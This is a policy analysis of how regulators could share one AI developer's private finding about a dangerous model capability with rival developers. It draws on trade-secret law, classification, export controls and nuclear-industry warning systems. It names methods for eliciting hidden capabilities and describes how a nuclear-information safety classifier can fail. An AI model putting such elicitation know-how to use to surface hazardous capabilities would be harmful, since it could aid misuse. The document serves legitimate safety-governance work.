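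The Supreme Court replaced the older test in 2019, after a South Dakota newspaper, the *Argus Leader*, asked how much individual shops received in food-stamp payments. The Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government receives it under an assurance of privacy. Justia's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019) notes that the government had long promised retailers this privacy to encourage them to join the programme. The Yale Journal on Regulation's *Food Marketing Institute* explains that the decision also ended the *National Parks* test for compulsory submissions.

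A therefore no longer has to prove competitive harm. Exemption 4 could even cover the fact that A's model crossed a threshold, which is probably not a trade secret. A regulator that wants A's cooperation but also wants to remain free to act on the report could promise not to release it to the public, while stating that it will use the report to test other models and may issue warnings that do not name A.

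### Suits to block a release

Exemption 4 allows an agency to withhold information but does not require it to. The Supreme Court established this in *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979), after Chrysler tried to stop a defence agency from releasing reports on its employment of women and minorities. The Court also held that a company cannot sue directly under the Trade Secrets Act. It can instead sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies make decisions, to block a release that would violate the Trade Secrets Act.

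Since 1987 an executive order has required agencies to warn a company before they release information it has marked as confidential, so A would normally have time to sue. The 2019 *Argus Leader* decision may also have strengthened such suits. The D.C. Circuit has read the Trade Secrets Act as covering at least as much as Exemption 4, so by broadening the exemption, the decision probably also broadened the range of information that officials may not disclose. An agency that wants to send B anything from A's report needs clearer legal authority than it did before the decision.

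### Protected critical infrastructure information

A could ask for more protection through the Protected Critical Infrastructure Information programme, which the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency runs under a 2002 law. The programme covers only information that a company submits voluntarily and that concerns the security of critical infrastructure. Agencies cannot release this information under federal or state public-records laws, and nobody can use it directly in a civil lawsuit if the company submitted it in good faith. Officials may not use it for regulation without the company's consent.

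The programme is a poor place for A's whole report because the ban on regulatory use would stop the regulator from relying on it when dealing with B. A could instead send the unpatched software flaws to the programme and the finding about its model to the regulator. The 2002 law does offer a useful example for onward sharing, because it lets the government warn other companies about a threat as long as the warning protects the source and any proprietary details.

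### Confidentiality in the European Union

Article 78 of the AI Act requires authorities to keep confidential the trade secrets they obtain while applying the act. Margoni and King read it together with the Trade Secrets Directive, which permits disclosures that EU law requires or allows. On their reading, an authority can examine a company's claim of secrecy and sometimes override it. The act requires developers to give detailed documents to regulators, more limited information to companies that build on their models, and a summary of the training data to the public. It does not provide for giving anything to a competing developer.

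The EU's Court of Justice took a similar view of secrecy claims in *CK v Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A credit-scoring company had cited trade secrets in refusing to explain an automated decision to the person it affected. The court held that an authority or court, rather than the company, must weigh such a claim case by case. The case concerned a person's rights under data-protection law, and B has no comparable right to A's method. The decision would help the AI Office question A's secrecy claims more than it would help B see the report.

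The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) introduced more practical rules in July 2026. When the Commission tests B's model, it can demand access to the model's weights and require B to switch off any logging that would record the test. This would do much to stop B's staff from learning A's method by watching the test.

If the Commission prepared to fine B and relied on A's report, the regulation would give B a copy with A's secrets removed. A few named lawyers and technical experts from outside B could normally read the full version, but they could not show it to B or use it for anything else. For three years after the investigation, they would have to tell the Commission if they joined B or another company in the same market. In exceptional cases, the Commission could withhold parts of the report even from them. These rules would give B a fair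 chance to challenge the evidence without letting its own engineers see A's method.

### California's approach

California relies less on case-by-case decisions. SB 53 exempts reports of critical safety incidents from the state's public-records law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), so officials do not have to separate out the secret parts when someone requests a report. The statute also exempts the quarterly summaries of risk from internal use. Before forwarding an incident report, officials must consider risks to cybersecurity, public safety and national security as well as trade secrets, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

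PolicyRisk's *California SB 53* notes that developers that redact their published documents must explain each redaction and keep the full text for five years. An investigator could check the redacted text later, but no official has to approve a redaction when the developer makes it. California is stricter about chemical accidents. Under the rules the City of Petaluma publishes, the local agency reviews a company's trade-secret claim and separates properly substantiated secrets from what the public may see.

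### A notice to B and C

Suppose a federal regulator receives A's report on 1 March, having promised A only that it will keep the report from the public. It has no power to order a retest and no special authority to disclose trade secrets. The most informative notice it could safely send to B and C might read:

> We have credible evidence that a current frontier model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in several hardened systems without human help. Other models of similar scale may have this ability, and tests that rely on careful prompts and standard tools may miss it. We ask you to retest your newest model before release, using the strongest methods in published research. These should include further training on relevant tasks, long runs with specialised tools, repeated attempts with feedback, and several copies of the model working together. By 15 April, please send us your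 findings, the methods you used, and the staff time and computing each method took.

The table compares the notice with A's report.

| In A's report | In the notice | What A might object to |
|---|---|---|
| A's name, its model and the scores | "A current frontier model" | B may guess the name |
| The usual tests missed the capability | Standard tests "may miss" it | B learns that it has to look harder |
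| Further training on security tasks, with long runs using purpose-built tools | Two items in a longer list of published methods | The list narrows B's search |
| 400 hours of staff time | A request for B's own figure | Nothing |
| Prompts, training tasks, tools and outputs | Nothing | Nothing |

To block the notice, A would have to show that it discloses confidential information and that the regulator lacks authority to disclose it. The list of methods is the most vulnerable part, so the regulator should keep a file showing where each method already appears in public and give A a few days to object to particular words. A court would probably be reluctant to treat a list of published techniques as A's secret, even if A's report prompted the regulator to compile it. A would do better to challenge the second sentence, because A discovered the failure of standard tests and kept it private. But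 that sentence describes a weakness in common tests and reveals little about how A overcame it.

With this wording, B may spend weeks on methods that A already knows are useless. The regulator could avoid this by asking A for permission to name the two methods that worked. A might well agree, because B would then face the same test.

The regulator would need a new statute to send the exact method without A's consent, and the pesticide law offers a starting point. It lets the EPA reveal even a manufacturing process when necessary to protect health or the environment from an unreasonable risk. Its payment scheme could also suit AI. B would pay A to use the method, and an arbitrator would set the price if they disagreed. The retest would go ahead in the meantime, just as a payment dispute does not delay a pesticide's registration. The pesticide law also forbids the EPA to give such data to foreign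 or multinational pesticide companies without the owner's consent. A similar rule for AI could exclude C if it were based abroad.

### Do companies claim too much?

Companies have little reason to limit what they claim as trade secrets. During the 1970s the EPA argued that "trade secrets" in pesticide law meant mainly formulas and manufacturing processes, but manufacturers won court rulings that the term could include health and safety data. Until Congress changed the law in 1978, those rulings stopped the agency from publishing much of the data behind its decisions and from considering it when reviewing another company's application.

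Gauci, a practising lawyer in Malta, expects similar trouble in Europe. In *Secrecy Without Oversight* (2025), he argues that Article 78 lets a company delay a regulator merely by asserting that information is confidential, while the regulator must show that it strictly needs the information. He gives no example of an AI developer doing this to the AI Office, which could not yet enforce the rules when he wrote. He also says the act fails to distinguish between telling a regulator and telling the public. That seems too harsh given the separate audiences that Margoni and King describe. But they share his concern about companies judging their own claims, and they want the company to prove the need for secrecy and an authority to decide and record its reasons.

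The simplest remedy is a marking rule. Under the California Health and Safety Code's *Identification of information believed to be a trade secret*, a company that submits certain information must identify the secret parts at once, and anything it leaves unmarked becomes public unless another exemption applies. This rule would be risky for capability reports, because if one of A's engineers forgot to mark the elicitation method in an urgent report, a dangerous method could become public. A regulator could give A several days to add the markings and keep hazardous details confidential whether or not A calls them trade secrets.

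Marking confidential material also does little good if a company marks every page. Gauci proposes giving companies 30 days to justify their claims, after which the regulator would automatically get access in a secure setting. The European Commission has since adopted a version of this for proceedings that may end in a fine. It can set a deadline for a company to justify each claim, supply a shareable version, and briefly describe each passage removed. If the company doesn't, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. Before disclosing anything the company still claims is secret, the Commission must give it a week to object, then wait at least another week after rejecting its objections. This procedure is reasonable for a fine but slow for a warning about a model due out next month, so a reporting law should require A to attach a shareable summary to its report from the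 start.

Penalties could discourage frivolous trade-secret claims. A 1986 US law on hazardous chemicals set a fine of $25,000 for each one. That sum would hardly deter a company with A's revenue, but a much larger one might lead its lawyers to delay an urgent report while they checked every line. The regulator could fine A only for claims it repeats after officials have asked it to justify them.

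## Government classification of capability findings

A regulator can keep a developer's report from the public and still act on it. Classification is stricter because it also limits who may read the report inside the government and at other developers, and in some cases a person who passes it on can go to prison. US officials can classify what the government learns by testing a private company's model, but they have much less power to classify what the company learns by itself.

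### What officials can classify

The main rules are in the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). An official can classify information only if four conditions hold:

1. The official has the authority to classify.
2. The US government owns or controls the information, or somebody produced it by or for the government.
3. The information falls into one of eight categories.
4. Its disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, in a way the official can identify or describe.

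Capability findings fit the categories easily. One covers weapons of mass destruction, and another covers "vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems" that relate to national security. The second condition is the obstacle, because if A tests its own model at its own expense, the government neither owns nor controls the result. Officials therefore cannot classify it, however dangerous it is.

A government contract might change this. Contractors who produce something they think needs classification must protect it and send it to the relevant agency, which has 30 days to decide. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each won Pentagon deals worth up to $200 million in July 2025. But a deal to supply AI tools to the military does not obviously turn a company's own safety tests into government information.

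If A sends its report to an agency, the agency controls that copy and could probably classify it. A could still discuss its own copy unless it had agreed not to. Officials have the most control over results they produce themselves, for example when the National Security Agency (NSA) tests A's model.

### Nuclear secrets and patents

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 sets separate rules for nuclear information. It defines "Restricted Data" as all data about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of materials such as plutonium, and the use of those materials to produce energy, except what the government has declassified. Data that fits this definition is restricted no matter who produced it and without anyone having to mark it, so lawyers call it "born secret". In 2001 the Department of Energy classified information about a laser method for enriching uranium that an Australian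 company, Silex, had developed privately.

A model that worked out an accurate nuclear weapon design from public physics might therefore create Restricted Data on the screen of a tester with no security clearance. The tester might not realise it, because judging whether the design would work requires classified knowledge. An expert who confirmed that the design was right would reveal part of the secret. This makes it hard for a developer to score its own tests of a model's nuclear weapons knowledge. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* reports that restricted information also makes it harder for developers to design tests and set meaningful thresholds.

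*United States v. Progressive* (1979) shows how broadly the government can apply this law. *The Progressive*, a magazine, planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had used public sources and interviews, not classified documents, but the government argued that the article contained Restricted Data. A federal judge temporarily barred publication because of the grave and irreparable harm it might cause. While the magazine was appealing, a newspaper printed a letter from another amateur researcher with similar information. The government dropped the case, and the article appeared that November.

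No appeals court decided whether the government may suppress nuclear information that private people work out themselves. The judge also relied on a clause in the Atomic Energy Act that allows such injunctions. Officials who wanted to stop A from publishing a biological or cyber method would have no equivalent clause, and US courts very rarely block publication in advance.

Patent law covers every field but applies only to people who seek a patent. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, if a defence agency concludes that publishing an application would harm national security, the patent office can order the applicant to keep the invention secret. Each order lasts up to a year, but the office can renew it, and the applicant can claim compensation. A developer can avoid such an order by not applying, and it has little reason to apply if it wants to keep its method secret, because a patent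 would normally publish the method.

| Finding | If A tests alone | If the government tests A's model |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | Officials generally cannot classify it | They can classify their results |
| Cyber | Officials generally cannot classify it | They can classify their results |
| Nuclear weapon design | It may be Restricted Data from the start | It may be Restricted Data from the start |

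The gap is in the first two rows. A could publish a method for eliciting biological capabilities that the government would have classified if its own testers had discovered it.

### What happens to A's finding

Suppose that on 1 March developer A gives the NSA its method. The NSA confirms the finding on A's model and classifies both the result and the method as Secret. Developer B plans to release its own model on 1 May, and it has a Pentagon contract and two safety testers with clearances. Developer C has no testers with clearances.

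B's testers can see the finding if they have signed a nondisclosure agreement and officials agree that they need to know it. They would also need an approved room and approved computers, so they probably couldn't repeat A's further training on B's ordinary machines. Anything they wrote that restated the method would be classified too. They might discover that B's model has the capability and be unable to tell B's chief executive how they know, so the chief executive would have to delay a major release on the word of two employees.

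Foreign staff would normally learn nothing, because clearances generally go only to US citizens. The 2009 White House order lets agencies share classified information with foreign governments under certain conditions but has no similar clause for foreign companies. If C were French, any warning would probably have to come through the French government, which might also have to keep the details from C.

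An agency that received the finding from the NSA might not be allowed to pass it to B either. It can send classified information to a "U.S. entity" without the originating agency's consent, unless that agency has required consent. U.S. entities include private companies that are part of the country's critical infrastructure, but it is unclear whether a frontier developer would count.

Few of these steps have deadlines:

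| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Decide whether to classify a contractor's information | 30 days |
| Clear a new tester at B or C | No limit in the order; usually months |
| Write an unclassified version | No limit; "whenever practicable" |
| Disclose to uncleared people in an emergency | Can be immediate |

The emergency clause applies only when disclosure is necessary to respond to an imminent threat to life or to defend the homeland. Officials might find it hard to argue that B's release in two months was such a threat. If they used the clause, they would have to disclose as little as possible to as few people as possible, and the information would remain classified.

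An unclassified version is therefore the best way to reach both B and C. Officials have to mark which parts of a document are classified, and they should put a small amount of classified material in a separate addendum when they can. The notice to B and C drafted earlier could serve as the unclassified version, though officials might classify even its list of published test methods. They may classify a collection of unclassified facts if the combination reveals something new that needs protection. A long list of methods probably wouldn't qualify, but a list of only the two that worked might.

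The encryption warning of 2 December 2026 shows how little such a notice can contain. The public statements did not describe what the AI companies had discovered, and an official would not say which companies had come forward, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. The NSA's guidance still told operators of sensitive networks to find and remove several unapproved encryption methods, Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds*. It is not publicly known whether officials classified the discoveries. B would find a similarly vague notice less useful because B needs to know how to test, while a network operator can replace an encryption method without knowing how somebody broke it.

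### Export controls

Even an unclassified method may be subject to export controls. The Commerce Department restricts the transfer of certain technology abroad, including some technology for developing hacking software. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign employee in California can count as an export to that employee's home country, although permanent US residents are exempt. State Department rules separately cover technical data about military weapons.

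A could usually report a software flaw to a foreign company that would repair it, because the Commerce rules exempt such reports. Sending a French developer the method that made a model find the flaw is less clearly exempt, because the developer would use it to test a model. A might need a licence, and the government has up to 90 days to decide on an application. The controls generally do not apply to published information, so the regulator's list of published methods could be sent abroad more easily than A's own account.

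If A's method were controlled, B would also have to keep it from some of its own foreign engineers, who might be the people best able to repeat the test.

### The nuclear classifier

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Department of Energy agency responsible for nuclear weapons, has used its secret knowledge to help one developer without revealing that knowledge to it. In April 2024, NNSA specialists began trying to extract dangerous information from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top-secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

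After a year of tests, the NNSA wrote a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. It prepared the list at a classification level that allowed sharing with Anthropic's team. Anthropic used it to build a classifier, a separate AI system that labels conversations much as a spam filter labels email. The company then generated hundreds of artificial conversations, ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked the labels. Anthropic refined the classifier and repeated the process. This process did not require Anthropic to show the agency its users' conversations or the agency to explain the secrets behind its list.

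Anthropic announced the classifier in August 2025. In preliminary tests, it caught 94.8% of the harmful conversations, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labeled 96.2% of all conversations correctly. These figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the test conversations were harmful, but harmful conversations are rare in real use. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is harmful and the classifier wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000, a rate too low to detect reliably in a test of a few hundred conversations. In a million conversations, it would catch about 95 of the 100 harmful ones and wrongly flag about 1,000 harmless ones.

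The classifier raised some false alarms once Anthropic began using it on a portion of Claude's traffic. During events in the Middle East, it flagged conversations that were only about the news. A second system that reviewed flagged conversations together correctly classified them as harmless. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic employees who did not know it was running.

Anthropic said it would share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could build similar safeguards with the NNSA. Its announcement names no developer that had agreed to do so. The arrangement depends on good relations with the government. In early 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop working with Anthropic's technology, and Salem considered what the dispute might mean for the NNSA partnership.

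The same approach could help with A's finding, but it would not replace the retest. A classifier can block dangerous requests from B's customers, but it doesn't show whether B's model could fulfill them. It also wouldn't help if someone stole a copy of the model and ran it without the classifier. Cyber requests are also harder to sort, because a security engineer and a criminal may ask for the same attack. The NSA could instead write an unclassified set of test tasks and mark B's answers itself. The Frontier Model Forum plans something similar for nuclear security, with tests that use no classified information. It can partly avoid the classification problem by focusing on the theft of nuclear material and the sabotage of power plants, which involve fewer weapons secrets.

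### Classified benchmarking

The White House's June executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directed agencies to develop a classified process for benchmarking cyber capabilities and to set a threshold for "covered frontier models". The director of the NSA decides which models meet it after consulting other officials. Agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so the order permits a warning to B but does not require one. The process does not cover biological or nuclear capabilities.

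Semafor's *View* reports that the White House discussed the accompanying voluntary framework with OpenAI and Anthropic but does not plan to publish the details. According to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba*, the White House also told developers that the programme would exclude open-weight models. So if C publishes its model for anyone to download, the programme will not test it, even though nobody could withdraw it afterwards.

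In late August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted access to "all the models". He did not say which companies were taking part, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. He also did not confirm that any developer had given the NSA an unreleased model. In September, federal agencies faced a lawsuit over the programme's undisclosed details, according to Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*.

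### Is classification worth its cost?

The best reason to classify A's method is that companies may not be able to protect it. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* relays a December 2026 Financial Times report that the two companies' security was at or just below level 3 on a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND. Reuters could not verify the report. Government systems for secret material have vetted staff, secure networks and penalties for leaks. But classifying the NSA's copy does not protect the copy on A's computers, so A would also have to move or delete it.

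Secrecy also keeps developers from training their models to pass the government's test. Semafor's columnist adds that early knowledge of new hacking abilities could be valuable for both attack and defence, which gives officials a reason to keep it private. This is a drawback for B, because the NSA breaks into foreign systems as well as protecting American ones, and it might prefer to use a newly discovered ability quietly rather than warn every developer.

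Classification also reduces the number of people who can find mistakes. Most academics and independent evaluators could not repeat the NSA's test, and B could not effectively challenge a result it was not allowed to see. Anyone with authorised access can formally contest a decision to classify, but an uncleared company may not know that the decision was made. Officials are not allowed to classify information to avoid embarrassment or restrain competition, but outsiders would have trouble proving that they had done so. Allies can receive classified findings only if American officials choose to share them, and in September the White House reportedly asked companies to keep new models from British testers.

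*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) proposes publishing the thresholds and keeping the test methods classified. Export rules have long worked this way, with public limits on the length of encryption keys, for example. From the published thresholds, B would learn when its model qualified for review, but not why its own tests had missed the capability. For A's finding, officials should also leave the kind of elicitation unclassified and restrict only the prompts, training tasks and working attacks. If they wrote the unclassified notice while deciding what to classify, B could begin its retest in March instead of waiting for clearances that might arrive after it had released its model.

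## How the nuclear industry spreads one plant's safety findings

US nuclear plants have a routine for passing one operator's findings to the others. When a plant finds a dangerous fault, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tells similar plants what to look for, and a confidential industry body does the same. Much of this routine grew out of a 1979 accident in which a reactor in Pennsylvania partly melted after a failure that engineers elsewhere had already seen and understood.

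### The warnings before Three Mile Island

In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The valve is meant to release steam when pressure in the reactor's cooling system gets too high, then close. Cooling water escaped through the open valve and the pressure fell, but the operators' gauge showed the water level rising. They apparently trusted the gauge and interfered with the emergency water supply. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and the operators closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes, so the mistake did no serious harm.

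The Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* lists warnings from several people who realised how much worse the event could have been. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which designed the reactor, wrote that the same event at full power might well have uncovered the core and damaged the fuel. A senior engineer there asked the company to give operators clearer instructions. In January 1978, an NRC official pointed out the likely operator error. That April, Babcock & Wilcox received a similar analysis from an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, and took nine months to reply. Neither Babcock & Wilcox nor the NRC alerted the other plants, although relief valves had stuck open at Babcock & Wilcox plants nine times before the accident.

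On 28 March 1979, the valve stuck open at Three Mile Island. A control-room light showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, but the operators assumed it had closed. They cut the emergency water from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100, and the valve leaked for more than two hours. The Kemeny Commission concluded that even with the valve open, the core would not have been damaged if the operators had not cut the water.

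Staff at Three Mile Island might not have acted on a warning even if one had reached the plant. Analysts without nuclear backgrounds screened the reports from other plants and sometimes took months to forward them. The reviewer in the training department often left them for several more months, and the department held one two-hour class a year on other plants' experience. An AI developer that received a notice about another developer's finding would likewise need someone with the skill and time to act on it.

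After the accident, the plant's operator sought $4 billion from the NRC for not telling it about the Davis-Besse event, according to Devanney's *TMI Lessons*. The NRC rejected the complaint.

### Notices, letters, bulletins and orders

The NRC sends "generic communications" to a whole class of plants. These have four main forms. The NRC can impose a new requirement only through an order, which is a separate legal instrument.

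| Form | What the NRC sends | Must plants answer? | Public comment first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information notice | Recent operating experience | No, but the NRC expects them to check whether it applies to them | No |
| Regulatory issue summary | Policy positions, endorsements of industry guidance, voluntary requests | No | Sometimes |
| Generic letter | A request for information, analysis or action on a technical issue | Yes | Usually, for at least 30 days |
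| Bulletin | An urgent request for information or action | Yes | No |
| Order | A binding instruction, or a change to a licence | They must comply | No |

The NRC's internal directive on the programme (NRC 2009) forbids staff to require "actions or commitments" through a bulletin, so they can require only a written response. According to the NRC's *Generic Communication Products*, that response is required under section 50.54(f) of its regulations, which obliges a plant to give sworn answers to help the NRC decide whether to change, suspend or revoke its licence. A plant can therefore decline to carry out an inspection that the NRC requests, but it has to explain why to officials who can order the inspection or shut the reactor.

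The forms differ greatly in speed. A branch chief can approve work on an information notice because it contains no requests to plants. A bulletin needs approval from senior managers, but expert committees can review it after it has gone out. The generic letter is slow because it has a comment period, and the NRC rarely uses it. The NRC's *Generic Letters* shows that the agency issued none in 16 of the 23 years from 2000 to 2022.

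The system can move within days in an urgent case. In 1992 a radioactive source separated from its equipment during a cancer patient's treatment, and the patient died, at least partly from a radiation overdose. Sixteen days after the death, the NRC learned of a second case in which a source had separated, and it issued a bulletin the next day.

After the attacks of September 2001, NRC security staff thought the normal process was too slow for their warnings, so they began sending plants "safeguards advisories" outside it. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Generic Communications Program* (2005) counted 65 security advisories by January 2005. In 40 of them, staff did more than pass on information, for example by asking plants to act or appearing to set new requirements, without the usual legal and technical reviews. The public could not see the advisories, although many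 contained no officially protected information.

The shortcut weakened the requests because federal law requires a clearance number on a request for information from ten or more companies. The safeguards advisories had none, so plants had grounds to ignore them. By 2009 the NRC had brought security advisories into its formal programme and barred staff from using them to require anything. The clearance rule could also affect the notice to B and C drafted earlier, in which a federal regulator asks developers for their test results. There are few frontier developers, but officials presume that a request to most of an industry goes to at least ten companies. The regulator should therefore obtain clearance for a standard request before it has a finding to send.

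### The duty to report defects

The NRC can warn other plants only about faults it knows of, and it learns of some through 10 CFR Part 21, a regulation that applies to suppliers as well as plants. A company that discovers a possible defect in a safety-related part generally has 60 days to evaluate it or send an interim report. If the defect could create a substantial safety hazard, staff must tell a director or responsible officer within five working days, and the company must notify the NRC within two days after that. The company must also send a written report within 30 days, listing the other places where it knows the part is in use. A supplier that cannot evaluate a defect itself must inform its customers so that they can. The NRC can fine a director or responsible officer who knowingly fails to notify it.

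A duty like the one in Part 21 would cover A's finding because it requires a report before anybody is hurt. California's law on critical safety incidents does not cover the finding. The deadlines would need to be shorter, though. If A first suspected the capability on 1 March and took the full 60 days to evaluate it, it would finish on 30 April, the day before B releases its model in the earlier example. A could then take more than a week to notify the regulator.

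What gets reported also depends on how the rule defines a reportable defect. Part 21 covers safety-related components, but the operator of Three Mile Island had not classified its relief valve as safety-related. A law that required AI developers to report only findings from a fixed list of tests could similarly miss a capability found by a new method.

### The confidential channel

After Three Mile Island, the Kemeny Commission recommended an industry-wide network to collect, analyse and spread operating experience quickly. It also wanted the industry to set and police its own standards, since a plant could meet every regulation and still be unsafe. It named the industry's new Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) as a body that might do this. All US nuclear operators now belong to INPO.

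INPO's first task was to sort the reports. The NRC had told plants to make sure their staff learned of important events elsewhere, so somebody had to screen reports of every event in the industry. NRC's *Use of INPO SEE-IN Program* (1982) put the number at several thousand a year. Under SEE-IN, INPO screens the reports once for all plants, studies the significant events with help from plants and equipment makers, and sends out the lessons. Each plant then works out which lessons apply to its own reactor.

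INPO expects more of its members than the NRC expects of plants that receive an information notice. The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), INPO's international counterpart, sends its members two kinds of report, which it describes in *Significant Operating Experience Reports (SOERs)*. A Significant Event Report analyses an event in depth, and plants should review it and act where it applies. A Significant Operating Experience Report contains recommendations, which members are expected to carry out. Peer review teams later visit plants to judge how well they have done so.

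INPO has no legal power, so it depends on pressure from the rest of the industry. Its review teams, which include staff from other power companies, visit each US plant about every two years. INPO grades the plant and discusses the grades with the industry's chief executives, so a bad grade can embarrass a chief executive in front of the others. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the mutual insurer that covers US plants, requires INPO membership and considers the grades when setting premiums.

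The NRC sets and enforces the legal minimum, while INPO presses plants to exceed it and promises them confidentiality in return for candour. *Nuclear (Information) Power* (Lochbaum, 2016) calls the two organisations' efforts to share operating experience parallel, but they also overlap. The NRC uses INPO's equipment failure data in its own analyses and received some of INPO's reports under confidentiality terms that the courts upheld in the *Critical Mass* case.

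The Frontier Model Forum resembles INPO's network for sending out reports, but it lacks the grades, site visits and shared insurer that would press one developer to act on another's warning.

### The cracks at Oconee

In February 2001 Duke Energy found an unusual kind of crack in the nozzles of Unit 3 at its Oconee plant in South Carolina. Nozzles are the metal tubes that carry control rods through the reactor's lid. Engineers already knew of cracks that ran along a nozzle and caused small leaks, but the Oconee cracks ran around it, so a nozzle might eventually break off and leave a hole through which cooling water would escape. Duke found more at Unit 2 in April, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Cracked nozzles lead to corrosion*. The only outward sign was a small deposit of boric acid, a chemical in the cooling water, on top of the lid.

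On 30 April 2001, the NRC issued *Information Notice 2001-05* to alert every operating plant with the same general type of reactor. On 3 August, it issued *Bulletin 2001-01* to ask each plant what cracks and leaks it had found, what it had inspected and repaired, and what it planned to do next. Plants had 30 days to answer some of the questions. During the autumn, NRC staff discussed the answers with individual plants in calls and meetings, and the agency told its inspectors to check the work on site.

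This led most of the plants at greatest risk to inspect for cracks. Nuclear Engineering International reported that 13 of the country's 69 reactors of this type had cracks or were highly susceptible to them. Of those 13, four had found and repaired cracks, seven had found none, and two had not yet inspected. One of those two was Davis-Besse, where the valve had stuck in 1977.

The NRC wanted inspections at the most susceptible plants done by 31 December 2001. FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until it shut down the reactor to refuel at the end of March 2002. NRC staff drafted an order to shut down the reactor but did not issue it. After negotiations, they agreed to let the company wait until 16 February, with some extra precautions in the meantime.

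The inspection found cracked nozzles and, on 7 March, a cavity where boric acid from a leak had corroded through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid. Only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick still held back the cooling water. The NRC sent other plants an information notice five days later and a bulletin six days after that. In February 2003 it ordered inspections at all plants with this type of reactor, two years after Duke found the cracks at Unit 3.

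### What a notice can achieve without an order

After the Oconee bulletin, 11 of the 13 reactors were inspected without an order, although some might have been inspected anyway during a routine shutdown. The problem arose at a FirstEnergy plant, where the company had a strong financial reason to delay. The NRC's inspector general concluded in December 2002 that the agency had let the reactor keep running largely to reduce FirstEnergy's costs, but the NRC's chairman disputed this. Whatever its motive, the agency could have ordered an inspection and instead negotiated the date. An AI regulator would face the same temptation to negotiate if B's retest threatened a major release.

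Requiring an answer also does little good if the answer is false. In 2006 FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary admitted that employees had knowingly misled the NRC while arguing that Davis-Besse could safely run past the end of 2001, and it agreed to pay $28 million. B could similarly overstate how hard it had tried to elicit A's capability. The regulator would want records of the retest and, for a model with a high starting probability, its own testers to repeat some of the work.

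The cavity was also a different problem from the one in the NRC's bulletin, which had asked about cracks. Workers discovered how badly the lid had corroded only because they were repairing cracked nozzles. Similarly, if the regulator tells B to look only for A's exact result, B may miss a related capability that its own model has and A's lacks.

It is hard to say how often such notices work. In 2005, the NRC's Office of the Inspector General found that the agency's programme tracked a communication only until the agency issued it. After that, managers for individual plants each followed up in their own way. An internal NRC study had concluded that the communications were effective, but the inspector general rejected this conclusion because the study's sample was too small. The sample was small partly because staff already believed the programme worked.

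One way to remedy bargaining over deadlines would be to change what happens if the regulator does nothing. At Davis-Besse, the reactor could keep running unless the NRC issued an order. A law for frontier models could instead bar B from releasing its model until it filed a retest result, and require officials to give written reasons for any extension. B would then bear the burden of delay rather than the public.

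### How well the comparison fits AI

Reactors are easier to group than AI models. The NRC knew which plants had the same type of lid, and engineers could estimate from a plant's age and operating temperature how likely its nozzles were to crack. An AI regulator has only rougher indicators, such as computing power. Reactors also change slowly, so a warning about nozzles stays useful for years.

Duke gave up very little by reporting its cracks. Power companies have traditionally served their own regions, and those that now compete to sell electricity do not win customers by having better reactor lids. They also know that an accident at one plant can bring new restrictions on them all. Frontier developers have some of the same interest in each other's safety, as the federal restrictions of June 2026 suggest, but A and B compete for the same customers. INPO's peer reviews would be especially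 hard to copy, because an engineer from A who inspected B's testing would see B's secrets, a problem that a shared auditor would avoid.

A description of a cracked nozzle is also fairly safe to publish, because it shows other plants where to look without giving anyone a means of causing harm. A's method is closer to the security weaknesses that the NRC handles through restricted advisories. An AI regulator should therefore learn as much from the trouble with those advisories as from the public bulletins, and decide in advance who may send a confidential warning, who reviews it and what the sender may ask for.

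The largest difference from AI is that nuclear plants operate under a licence. A plant's operator answers a bulletin knowing that the NRC can shut the plant down, which probably also makes INPO's advice harder to ignore. US AI developers have no comparable licence, though the European Commission's power to restrict a model is closer to the NRC's. Congress could require developers to answer similar bulletins without creating a full licensing system, provided that it also gave an agency power to stop a release when the answer was missing or inadequate.

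The nuclear timetable at its fastest would be quick enough for A's case. If the regulator matched the pace of March 2002, it would send B and C a notice on 6 March and a bulletin on 12 March. With 30 days to answer, they would reply by 11 April, almost three weeks before B's planned release on 1 May. In the Oconee case, the first notice took more than two months and the bulletin more than five. At that pace, B would release its model before the regulator sent the bulletin with its questions.

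## How the FDA extends a safety finding to a class of drugs

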